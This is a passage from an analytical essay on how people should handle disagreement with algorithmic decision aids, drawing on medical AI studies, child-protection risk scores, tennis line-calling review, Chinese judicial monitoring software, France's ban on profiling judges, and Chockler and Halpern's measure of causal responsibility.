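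One of their own examples suggests that the obligation may do little to resolve disagreements. A system that recommended referrals for eye disease had an error rate of 5.5 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for the best specialist in the study. If we assume for simplicity that each referral is a yes-or-no question and that the mistakes are independent, the two would disagree in about 11 percent of cases, and the system would be right in 55 percent of those. Always deferring to the system would be slightly better than never deferring, but it would still give the wrong answer in 45 percent of disagreements. So a specialist can have little reason to drop the matter when a system disagrees, even if the system is more accurate overall.

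Bjerring and Busch discuss future systems, which they assume will have more information than any doctor. They also report that in the eye study, specialists came much closer to the system's performance once they could read the patient's history and notes. A hotline caseworker who has heard the nurse is in a similar position.

In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) consider a harder case, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree about a possible skin cancer and are about equally confident. They suggest that deferring to the algorithm would be reasonable because it has probably learned from several expert clinicians. This is a good reason if the experts' individual mistakes cancel out, but they won't if the whole profession tends to miss the same thing.

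Even when a system is accurate, deferring to it can also leave people unable to explain their decisions. Doctors are supposed to decide together with their patients, using reasons that both understand, and a doctor who follows an opaque system cannot give those reasons. Bjerring and Busch conclude that doctors who meet their epistemic obligation to defer will violate this ideal, and they leave the conflict unresolved. A caseworker who follows an opaque score has the same difficulty when a parent asks why an investigator has come.

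### The power to overrule

Most official guidance takes the opposite approach. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, which all call for a person to be able to override the machine. Medical students seem to agree. In the survey *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5 percent of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and 8.4 percent thought the algorithm's should.

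Pozzi and colleagues object that the guidance gives people the power to overrule a system but doesn't explain when to use it. A doctor who dislikes algorithms can then override a reliable one for no good reason. They could find no well-documented medical disaster of this kind, so their example is a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park. A member of staff overruled a computerised safety system, and the crash that followed seriously injured five people.

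The accident is a warning about overrides, but it is not a reason to forbid them. If nobody could overrule the system, its mistakes would go uncorrected. The value of overrides depends on how often they are right, and an organisation can learn this only if it finds out what happened afterwards.

### A second doctor when the machine objects

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a compromise they call the *rule of disagreement*. The doctor makes a diagnosis and the software then produces its own. If the two match, the doctor may go ahead. If they conflict, the doctor has to get a second opinion from another doctor.

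One argument starts from how doctors handle disagreements with each other. Each gives reasons, and either one of them changes their mind or they find out what further evidence they need. Diagnostic software can't exchange reasons in this way. The doctor must not ignore its diagnosis, since it is there as a check, but can't correct its mistakes by giving it reasons, so the burden of proof falls entirely on the doctor. A second human being can exchange reasons with the doctor and share responsibility for the result.

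Kempt and Nagel compare the software to a colleague who sends a doctor a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before anyone can ask about it. They hold that the doctor should not just adopt the colleague's view, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. But if the colleague had agreed with the doctor, nobody could ask about the reasons then either, yet under the rule of disagreement the doctor could proceed.

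Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that two doctors may reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, so they need to compare reasons to find out whether they really agree. A doctor who takes the software's output as confirmation therefore has to justify doing so. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if a second doctor is required when the doctor and the software disagree, one is also required when they agree. Every patient would then need a second doctor, and the software would make diagnosis slower.

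How serious the problem is depends on how far the software's mistakes overlap with the doctor's. Suppose each is right in 80 of every 100 yes-or-no diagnoses:

| Software's judgments | Cases that go to a second doctor | Doctor's mistakes that the software contradicts | Mistakes that both make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the doctor's | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| Echo the doctor's half of the time | 16 | 8 | 12 |
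| Always echo the doctor's | 0 | 0 | 20 |

As the overlap grows, the rule takes less work and catches fewer errors. A hospital that monitored only the number of conflicts would see that number halve between the first row and the second, and might well conclude that its doctors had improved.

Still, Jongsma and Sand's conclusion is too strong. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two readers look at every image. AI support cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Readers found 6.4 cancers per thousand women with it and 5.0 without it, and the number of cancers discovered between screenings was no higher with AI support. The trial did not test the rule of disagreement, but it shows that at least one kind of diagnosis can manage with much less human double-checking. A hospital could also send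 a random tenth of the cases where the doctor and the software agree to a second doctor. In the middle row of the table, this would mean about eight extra opinions per hundred patients, and after a few months the hospital could roughly estimate how many mistakes the doctor and the software share.

The second doctor also needs some protection, because they may simply repeat the first doctor's opinion if they hear it before looking at the scan. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received wrong advice that was said to come from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally whichever source was named.

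### Who has to give reasons

Each of these rules affects whether a person must justify following the system or departing from it. Bjerring and Busch write that a practitioner can be "excused" from following a superior system because of practical know-how, which treats following it as normal and departing from it as needing a defence. The software can have the same effect. Allegheny County's default setting, for example, makes a supervisor take an extra step to close a high-scoring report but not to investigate it.

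Requiring supervisors to explain in writing when they override a score, but not when they agree with it, makes both right and wrong overrides rarer. If the explanation takes fifteen minutes, a tired supervisor will let some wrong scores stand. The explanation may also count against the supervisor later if the child in the case comes to harm.

There is a case for requiring staff to justify only their overrides if the system is much more reliable than they are, since most overrides would then be mistakes. Otherwise, it is better to require a justification for accepting the system's advice as well. Sánchez endorses the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol's recommendation that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a machine's advice on grounds other than that the machine produced it, and should write the justification down. For a hotline, one line might be enough, such as "16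 fits what the nurse reported" or "16 reflects investigations before 2019, and the household has changed". The agency also has to give staff time to write it.

### A small clot in the lung

Pozzi and colleagues test all three rules on an invented patient. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with mild chest pain and a racing heart. A scan shows a small clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries. Untreated clots in the lung can be fatal, but clots this small may not need treatment, and anti-clotting drugs can cause serious bleeding. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. An imaginary system, PE-TER, which performs about as well as human doctors, recommends a full dose of anti-clotting drugs. Dr. Parker, an experienced doctor, would give none and monitor the patient closely.

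PE-TER had no information that the patient looks stable and is frightened of these drugs because of earlier bad experiences, so if Parker defers to it, the treatment will not take either fact into account. If Parker overrules PE-TER, the hospital loses a useful prompt. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the recommendation might lead Parker to reconsider and prescribe a short course of the drugs. This would be sensible if a short course suits some patients of this kind. But a compromise is not necessarily safer, because half a treatment can carry the risks of both options.

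They give two reasons against calling a second doctor. Treatment has to be prompt, and the second doctor might suggest another treatment, leaving three opinions to reconcile. The objection about time is weak here because Parker plans to wait and watch, and a ten-minute phone call would hardly delay that. It would be much stronger if Parker wanted to give the drugs and PE-TER did not.

Pozzi and colleagues draw the lesson that doctors should first work out what kind of disagreement they have. They distinguish three kinds, which call for different responses:

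- *Evidence.* Parker has seen and talked to the patient, while PE-TER may have had little more than the scan. The remedy is to check whether the system had the missing fact and, if possible, to enter it and run the system again.
- *Weighing.* Both know about the earlier bleeding but differ on how much it matters. Another experienced doctor can help with this.
- *Values.* Both accept the same risks but differ on which outcome is worse. Another doctor has no special authority here, but the patient does.

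A conflict can be about values alone. Suppose that PE-TER and Parker both estimate a 3 percent chance of serious harm from the clot without drugs and a 5 percent chance of a major bleed with them. Treatment is better if harm from the clot is twice as bad as a bleed, because 2 × 3 is more than 5, but monitoring is better if the two are equally bad. More accurate software or a second scan would not settle the disagreement.

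The distinction also helps to decide when patients should have the last word. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that patients cannot reasonably decide between a doctor and a machine when they cannot assess either. That is right for conflicts about the evidence or how to weigh it, but patients can know whether they fear a bleed or a clot more without understanding a neural network.

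At the hotline, the nurse's call creates a conflict about evidence. A long file may create a conflict about how to weigh the evidence, because past investigations can be a sign of danger or a sign that the agency has already looked and found little. If the caseworker's trade-off between overlooking children in danger and making needless visits differs from the one built into the tool's threshold, the conflict is about values, and the agency's managers should settle it.

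A bare recommendation does not show which kind of conflict it has caused. "Full dose" combines estimates of risk with a view of how bad each outcome is, and Parker cannot separate them. If PE-TER displayed the two risks instead, Parker could at least tell whether the disagreement is about facts. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that there should be no standard procedure for all disagreements. But a caseworker with a few minutes per report needs some procedure, and a good first question is whether the software had the information that worries the caseworker.

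### Whether a reliable output replaces one's own reasons

The rules also depend on what a reliable judgment does to the reasons a person already has. On one view, the judgment is *pre-emptive*, meaning it replaces those reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the main argument for this view, which he traces to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If a source has a better track record than you, your best chance of being right is to adopt its view. Mixing in your own reasons only lowers your accuracy towards what it would be without the source.

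Suppose the software is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the caseworker in 70, with independent mistakes. Their answers conflict in 34 cases, and the software is right in 27 of them. A caseworker who always follows the software is right 90 times, while one who follows it in half of the conflicts, depending on mood, is right 80 times.

Something like this may have happened in a trial that Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, and those without it 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with access were free to combine the model's reasoning with their own, but nearly all of its advantage disappeared. The trial did not establish why, though clumsy questions to the model could be part of the reason. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a stronger one would have a larger advantage for physicians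 to lose.

Lange defends the rival *total evidence* view, on which the machine's output is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. He has three objections to pre-emption:

- Because an AI is so often right, people may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. A caseworker who believes that the 16 includes the nurse's call has made this mistake.
- An AI doesn't hesitate or contradict itself in ways that would alert people to a failure, so they may go on trusting it after it has gone wrong. This is less true of a system with a good confidence report.
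- A doctor who gives up their own reasons gets no others in return, only a verdict.

The example with 34 conflicts can also support Lange's view. Suppose that in 6 of them the caseworker knows something relevant that the software did not have, and is right in 5 of those 6. Overriding the software only in those 6 raises the number of correct decisions from 90 to 94, which is better than either judge alone. But if the caseworker sees a special circumstance in 20 of the conflicts, overrides the software in all of them and is right in only 6, the number falls to 82. So the total evidence view gives better results only if people can recognise the cases in which they know more, and the evidence on this is discouraging. The radiologists followed bad advice that they could have recognised as bad, and the physicians with GPT-4 apparently failed to use good advice.

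Double counting can also return when people add their own reasons to the machine's. If a caseworker is worried by the file and the software has already used the same file, the worry is not a further reason. Pre-emption is right on this point, and a careful version of the total evidence view leads to the same conclusion, since under it people should add only what the machine lacks.

Lange's practical rule comes close to this. People should defer to the system by default, but reconsider if the question is outside what the system has been tested on, if there are signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if they have reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. When none of these applies, the caseworker's own reasons do not affect the outcome, which is also what a defender of pre-emption would want, so the two sides are closer in practice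 than their definitions suggest.

Some philosophers reject the whole discussion because they think machines cannot be authorities. *Experts or Authorities? (2024)* argues that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, and that only the combination of a system and a person who has learned to use it well can be an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert. The argument from track records seems to require only that kind of authority. We trust a thermometer over our own guess about a fever although it understands nothing. Understanding matters when something has gone wrong, because an expert can often tell that a case is outside their competence, while a thermometer left in hot tea displays 60 degrees with no sign that this isn't a body temperature.

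Pozzi and colleagues would rather not speak of authority for either machines or doctors, because the term suggests that one side's evidence may be set aside. Their warning is fair for treatment decisions with several reasonable options, but less helpful for a narrow question on which either the machine or the doctor has an excellent record and the other does not.

### Keeping the ability to disagree

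All this assumes that the person still has a judgment of their own to contribute. Lange claims that his view helps preserve that judgment, because people who have to look for reasons not to defer will stay in practice. Kempt and Nagel make a similar claim for the rule of disagreement, under which doctors still have to make the first diagnosis themselves.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI to point out adenomas in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in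 colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of procedures before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after it (145 of 648), a drop of 6 points with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The AI in this study drew the doctor's attention to a spot, and the doctor judged what was there, so its output was one reason among others, much as Lange recommends. If the drop is real, keeping people involved is not enough to preserve their skill, and occasional practice does not seem to be enough either. The doctors did an average of 34 procedures without the AI in those last three months.

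The result is less damaging to Kempt and Nagel because the AI marked growths while the doctor was still searching, whereas their rule would have the doctor finish first. But they concede in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that doctors may be tempted to look at the machine's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis, which would be worth the small inconvenience.

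It is uncertain whether the drop is real. The centres randomly assigned patients to a colonoscopy with or without the AI once it was in use, but this does not make the comparison with the earlier months more reliable. Sánchez points out that the patients may have differed, or that detection may have changed with the season or for other reasons. Romańczyk told *Fortune* that the result was a surprise, and guessed that overreliance on the AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). Sánchez's search found no other study that measured loss of skill directly. There is also some evidence against a loss of skill, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal.

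Even if the loss is real, it has to be weighed against the higher detection rate when doctors use the AI. In one of the randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, the detection rate rose from 20.3 to 29.1 percent with an AI, and in another from 40.4 to 54.8. If the AI adds 8.8 points, the smaller of these gains, and doctors lose 6 points when they work without it, a clinic would detect adenomas in more patients overall if it used the AI in more than about 40 percent of its colonoscopies. The figures come from different hospitals, so this is only a rough guide. The loss also falls on different patients from the gain, because a patient whose clinic has no AI that day gets a doctor who is worse at finding adenomas than before.

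A loss of skill would also make a conflict weaker evidence that the software is wrong. In the example above, with the software right 90 times in 100 and the caseworker 70, the caseworker is right in about one conflict in five. If the caseworker's accuracy falls to 60, that drops to about one in seven. A rule of always deferring to the software can therefore look more justified over time, because following it weakens the judgment that might have shown the rule to be wrong. The second doctor in Kempt and Nagel's rule would be no help if all the doctors in the hospital had worked with the same software for years.

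No single caseworker or doctor can prevent this. The organisation decides how often staff work unaided and whether anyone measures how well they do. Sánchez proposes regular tests of unassisted performance, which clinics can safely run on old scans. A hotline could use old reports in the same way. Withholding the score on some live reports would be a more realistic test and would keep caseworkers in practice, but if the score prevents injuries, as it did in Grimon and Mills's trial, some children might be injured because it was withheld.

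## Systems that check the decision-maker

Kempt and Nagel's software provides an assessment of the patient, though only after the doctor has made a diagnosis. By contrast, the notice that it would be unusual to close the nurse's report is about the caseworker's decision.

In this kind of check, the caseworker decides first, then the software compares the decision with some standard and flags it if the difference is large enough. The caseworker then changes the decision, explains it or ignores the flag, and the software keeps a record. The pressure a flag creates depends largely on who else learns of it. If nobody does, it is a private prompt, like a spelling checker. The agency could instead require a written explanation before the report can close, or have the software send the flag to a supervisor. The caseworker might see the same words on the screen in all three versions.

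### A second look at a mammogram

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either sees something suspicious, a conference that includes a head radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could use software with a "safety net". If a radiologist has read the images as normal but the software rates them highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to look again, though the radiologist can reject the alert.

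At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women. Alerts appeared for 2,233 of them, and radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may overstate the benefit, because a second radiologist read many of the women's images without the software and might have noticed the cancer.

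Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled about the same share of women. The 204 diagnoses come to about 0.8 per thousand, so the alerts could explain most of the difference. But radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, so the comparison was not randomised. The software had already tagged more than half of the scans as normal, and some radiologists read the tagged scans with it and then went back to their old program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the software, adjusted for this statistically.

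The software also rated 3,140 scans in the comparison group highly suspicious, but no radiologist saw those alerts. Radiologists will have found many of the cancers in those scans unaided, and the study needed a comparison group. Still, the check produces warnings about patients that clinics did not have before, and a clinic needs a reason to withhold one from the doctor.

The safety net alerts radiologists only when they rate a scan normal and the software flags it as suspicious, so an accepted alert can only lead to more tests. With the software, radiologists found 1.4 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ per thousand women, compared with 0.8 without it. This early growth may never become dangerous, so some of the women diagnosed with it probably had treatment they did not need, though their doctors cannot tell which ones.

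### Better reasons for the same verdict

A system can also privately question a person's reasons without disputing the conclusion. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference where researchers review each other's papers. About half of 44,831 reviews were randomly selected, and a system of five language models could comment on each of them an hour after the reviewer submitted it. The comments pointed out vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The models did not see the reviewer's scores or suggest new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

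Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first leaves out 2,692 reviews that were selected for comments but received none because they were already good. When these are included, at least 22 percent of the selected reviews changed, so most of the effect remains. In 100 blind comparisons, two AI researchers preferred the revised review 89 times, though all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the comments they received.

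Average scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3 percent, against 30.8 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A rejected author still benefits from a clear explanation, much as the job seekers at Jobindex wanted a reason for their rejection. But an agency should not expect comments of this sort to catch many wrong decisions.

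### How review changes the mistakes people make

Professional tennis introduced a far more public check in 2006. A player who disagrees with an umpire's in-or-out call can challenge it. Hawk-Eye, a camera system, then shows on a stadium screen where the ball landed, and an incorrect call is overturned in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared umpires' initial calls in 109 matches from before players could challenge calls and 589 matches in which they could. The comparison was possible because Hawk-Eye had already recorded ball positions at some tournaments before the change.

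Umpires called more close balls "in" once their calls could be reviewed. For balls that landed out by less than 20 millimetres, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25 percent. For balls that landed in by less than 20 millimetres, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points.

The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct than a wrong "in" call. If the umpire wrongly calls a ball in and play continues, the reversal settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so after the reversal the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. After Hawk-Eye exposed a mistake, umpires also shifted their later close calls in the same match away from that kind of mistake, and they shifted further after a wrong "out".

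The raw figures for every 100 balls landing within 100 millimetres of the line are:

| | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| First calls under review | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Still wrong after challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Almog and colleagues found no overall sign that review made tennis officials careless, although many people expect workers to take less care when someone else will catch their mistakes. With controls for speed, score and other features, first calls were 1.1 percentage points more accurate under review, a difference that could be due to chance. For serves landing within 20 millimetres of the line, however, the rate of mistakes rose by 7.3 percentage points.

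Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and when Almog and colleagues limited the analysis to tournaments with data from both periods, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They cite two 2026 studies of baseball's new challenge system that also found that umpires adjusted their calls.

The same thing could happen at the hotline. Suppose the caseworker agrees with the agency that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless visit, so the threshold for investigating is 20 percent. The software now demands an explanation for closing a report like this one but not for investigating it. Let k stand for how much the caseworker minds giving the explanation, on the same scale as the costs of the two mistakes. Closing the report then costs the caseworker p × C_FN + k, and investigating looks better when:

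p > (C_FP − k) / (C_FP + C_FN)

If C_FP is 1, C_FN is 4 and the explanation is half as unwelcome as a needless visit, the threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.10. An agency would normally choose that threshold only if it thought a missed case was nine times as bad as a needless visit. An investigator now visits the family at 16 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about the family or about how bad either mistake is.

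In tennis, the shift is nearly harmless because both players hit balls close to the line, so each gains from some wrong "in" calls and loses from others. In child protection, the two kinds of mistake harm different people. A check that makes closing a report uncomfortable protects some children but leads to needless visits to other families. The agency may be right to accept that tradeoff, but it should do so deliberately.

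No one seems to have intended the shift in tennis. A leading official told Almog and colleagues that umpires had not been told to call more balls in. The umpires made the extra mistakes, but whoever wrote the rule about replaying points gave them a reason to. An agency that designs a check has a similar responsibility, and testing the software on old files won't reveal the problem. Applying Hawk-Eye's correction rates to umpires' old calls would have predicted 10.2 remaining mistakes per hundred close balls. The real figure was lower, at 9.0. But if a wrong "in" call were more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, the change in umpires' behaviour would make the system less valuable than predicted.

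### When an unusual decision is right

Hawk-Eye compares a line call with its measurement of where the ball landed, which has an average error of 3.6 millimetres. Software that checks prison sentences compares them with what other judges did, because nobody can measure the correct sentence for a burglary.

The Diplomat (2019) reports that some Chinese courts were developing an "abnormal judgment warning". If a judgment differs significantly from those in similar cases, the system automatically warns the judge's superiors, who can then begin supervising the judge. The courts used it mainly for criminal sentences. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic control and judicial conformity* (2026), based on fieldwork in China, describes systems that also guide judges directly. Judges must search for similar cases before ruling, alerts flag drafts that diverge from earlier rulings or administrative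 guidelines, and some platforms propose corrections. One provincial court described the change as moving from "person-watching-person" to "algorithm-watching-person".

Suppose a man steals from his employer to pay for his daughter's medicine, then confesses and repays everything. If the court's database records only the sum stolen and any earlier convictions, a lenient sentence will look abnormal. A judge who rightly considered the circumstances will have to explain the sentence, while a colleague who imposes the usual one without reading the file will not. Almog and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail which suggests that judges do care about being open to criticism in this way. Lenient recommendations affected judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same, perhaps because judges could point to the recommendation if they were criticized.

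Even a good check flags many decisions that are not mistakes. In the PRAIM study, only 9 percent of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer. Until then, a hospital that held alerts against its radiologists would mostly be faulting them for readings that nobody has shown to be wrong.

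A system that compares decisions with past practice can also become stricter over time. If it flags sentences unusually far from the average, and judges respond by moving closer to that average, the spread of sentences shrinks and smaller departures count as unusual the next year. Any bias in the earlier sentences stays in the average, and a judge who tries to correct for it triggers a warning.

### Independence and the case for consistency

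Judges are supposed to decide without pressure from the government, the parties or their own superiors. A warning to a superior threatens this independence even if the superior never acts on it, because a judge who hopes for promotion has a reason to avoid warnings. Such warnings also give power to whoever decides which cases count as similar. According to the University of Cologne article, this is often internal court authorities and not the law. The Jamestown Foundation describes a Chinese system in which each court decides in advance what kinds of case to flag for a higher court, where a person then judges whether the case needs supervision. A court president who wanted harsher sentences for striking workers could get them by choosing harsh earlier cases for the comparison, without calling the judge.

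Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, has criticised China's court software for limiting judges' discretion. The Decoder reports that Zhang accepted the software might improve efficiency and fairness somewhat, but warned that it would make people dependent on it.

The best reply appeals to the defendants' interests. Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should not get different sentences because one of them drew a stricter judge, and in China such disparities have long been a serious problem. Judges are independent so that defendants get a decision based on law and evidence, and this does not entitle them to be severe on a whim. Similarly, a woman whose cancer a radiologist missed has a much stronger interest in the alert than the radiologist has in avoiding a moment's discomfort.

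Chinese courts also supervised judges before they had software to do it. The China Justice Observer explains that court leaders used to review rulings directly, which interfered with the judges' independence. Reforms from 2014 restricted this practice, but then people worried that nothing restrained the judges, and the Supreme People's Court introduced the rule on similar cases. A warning that the judge can answer in writing may be better than a superior who rewrites the draft.

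This is a reason to compare sentences, but a weaker reason to send the result to a superior. A judge who learns privately that a draft sentence is far above the usual range can correct a careless mistake or keep the sentence for good reasons. If the judge keeps it, the losing side can ask another court, through an ordinary appeal, to review the ruling and give its reasons in public. In tennis, too, it is up to the players to ask for a review. Relying on objections would work less well at the hotline, where a parent may object to an investigation but nobody is likely to object on behalf of a child whose report the agency closed. A supervisor could instead review a random sample of both flagged and unflagged decisions, which would catch some wrongly closed reports without giving caseworkers a reason to avoid flags.

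### France's ban on comparing judges

A pattern over several hundred cases is much better evidence that something is wrong with a judge than one unusual sentence, but in France it can be a crime to compile such evidence. When the country began to publish court decisions as open data with the judges' names, Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018), in *Amendement no 1425*, proposed a ban on reusing the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. The National Assembly adopted the amendment, and the ban became part of article 33 of the 2019 justice reform.

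The amendment's stated purpose was to prevent rankings that would show, for example, that one judge is more repressive than another or sides more often with women. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* recounts an official inquiry's fears that litigants could use scores for individual judges to target them personally or manoeuvre to get a favourable one, and that the scores might lead the public to believe outcomes depend on who the judge is.

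China and France thus respond to differences between judges in nearly opposite ways. Chinese courts measure the differences and press judges to reduce them. French law bars outsiders from measuring differences between named judges, which protects judges from pressure but does nothing for a defendant whose judge is harsher than the rest. The public may read any ruling with the judge's name on it, but a single ruling seldom reveals bias. The ban may also obstruct research. Kleinberg and colleagues' bail analysis depended on comparing lenient with strict judges, and anyone who sorted published French rulings by judge to do the same would seem to break the law.

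The dispute in France has since moved to whether published decisions should name judges and clerks. A judges' union, the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), wants all their names hidden. In June 2026, the National Assembly adopted *Amendement n° 6* (Houlié, 2026), which deleted an article that would have hidden the names systematically. Houlié argued that hiding them would make rulings harder to understand and could weaken the rights of the defence.

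A court could keep most of the benefits of both policies by showing each judge, and nobody else, how their sentences compare with those of colleagues who hear similar cases. Judges who had never noticed that they were stricter with one group could then reconsider, and neither litigants nor superiors could use the figures against them. But a judge who doesn't care could ignore the figures.

### Questions without an answer

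A *reflection machine* prompts the decision-maker with questions and offers no answer. When the caseworker marks the report "close", the software might display the question, "What would have to be true for this child to be in danger, and how do you know it isn't?" The caseworker has no score to defer to or average to imitate, so in principle the judgment remains theirs. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) proposes a related arrangement in which people and software both examine their own reasoning and the software helps people notice possible "moral blind spots".

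A question can still reveal the software's answer if the software asks only when it disagrees, because caseworkers will soon learn that a question means disagreement. Suppose it disagrees with 10 decisions in every 100. If it also asks about 10 of the other 90, chosen at random, a question signals disagreement only half of the time, but caseworkers have twice as many questions to answer. The software also has to question decisions to investigate as often as decisions to close. Otherwise the questions lower the caseworker's threshold in the same way as a one-sided demand for explanations.

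The comments at ICLR were fairly close to a reflection machine, since they were mostly requests for reviewers to be more specific and did not recommend whether to accept the paper. They improved the reasons reviewers gave but had little effect on their verdicts. A radiologist who has overlooked a tumour probably needs more than a prompt to reflect. The alerts in PRAIM marked the suspicious region, and radiologists would probably find fewer cancers if the mark were replaced with "Are you sure?" Questions are better suited to decisions that depend on values or on facts the software lacks, such as what the nurse said on the phone.

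## Measuring each party's causal share

A caseworker may sign the form, but a score, a default setting and a supervisor may all have shaped the decision. Each can count as a cause, so an all-or-nothing test of causation does little to separate them. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that rate a party's causal role from 0 to 1. One measures how close a person's act came to deciding a single outcome. Another uses many cases to estimate how far the machine's output determines what the person does.

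### How close a vote came to deciding

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from two elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result by voting the other way. If the candidate wins 11–0, no supporter could have done so alone, so a simple test ("would the result have been different without this vote?") implies that nobody caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern instead treat a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive after some changes to the other votes. With k for the smallest number of changes needed, the *degree of responsibility* is:

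degree = 1 / (1 + k)

In the 6–5 election, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch before one supporter's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. A vote that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

Suppose the agency applies to remove a child when at least two of three votes favour it. The caseworker and the supervisor have one vote each, and a score above the threshold counts as the third. All three favour removal. One of the other two votes would have to change before the caseworker's became decisive, so the caseworker's degree of responsibility is 1/2, down from 1 when the caseworker decided alone.

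The degree depends on the agency's rule as well as on the votes:

| Votes needed for removal | Result | Caseworker's degree | Sum of all degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caseworker's only | 1–0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 3–0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two of three | 3–0 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Two of three, with the caseworker in the majority | 2–1 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 3–0 | 1 | 3 |

The caseworker votes for removal in every row, so the agency can triple the caseworker's degree just by rewriting the rule.

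As the last column shows, the degrees need not add up to one, so a degree of 1/2 doesn't mean that the caseworker bears half of a fixed amount of responsibility. Adding people to a decision also need not reduce anyone's degree. Suppose that one vote out of three is enough to send an investigator, all three people vote against it, and the child is then injured. If a visit would have prevented the injury, changing any one vote would have prevented it too, so each person has a degree of 1.

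The result also depends on how the votes influence one another, which a file recording a 3–0 vote would not show. Suppose the supervisor always copies the software. If the score had been below the threshold, the supervisor would have voted against removal too, and the caseworker would have lost 2–1. The software's output was therefore decisive by itself, with a degree of 1. The caseworker's vote is decisive only if the supervisor disagrees with the software. If we allow that possibility, the caseworker's degree is still 1/2. But Chockler and Halpern let the person building the model exclude unreasonable possibilities, and this supervisor never disagrees with the software. If we exclude that possibility, the caseworker's degree falls to 0, because no other change to the votes would make the caseworker's vote decisive.

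These numbers are better for comparing people than for measuring exact amounts. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2^k might sometimes match our intuitions better. That would leave the caseworker's degree at 1/2 but reduce that of each voter in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. Chockler and Halpern point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election and a voter in the majority of a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, although the second might reasonably feel less responsible. They concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

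### What the caseworker believed

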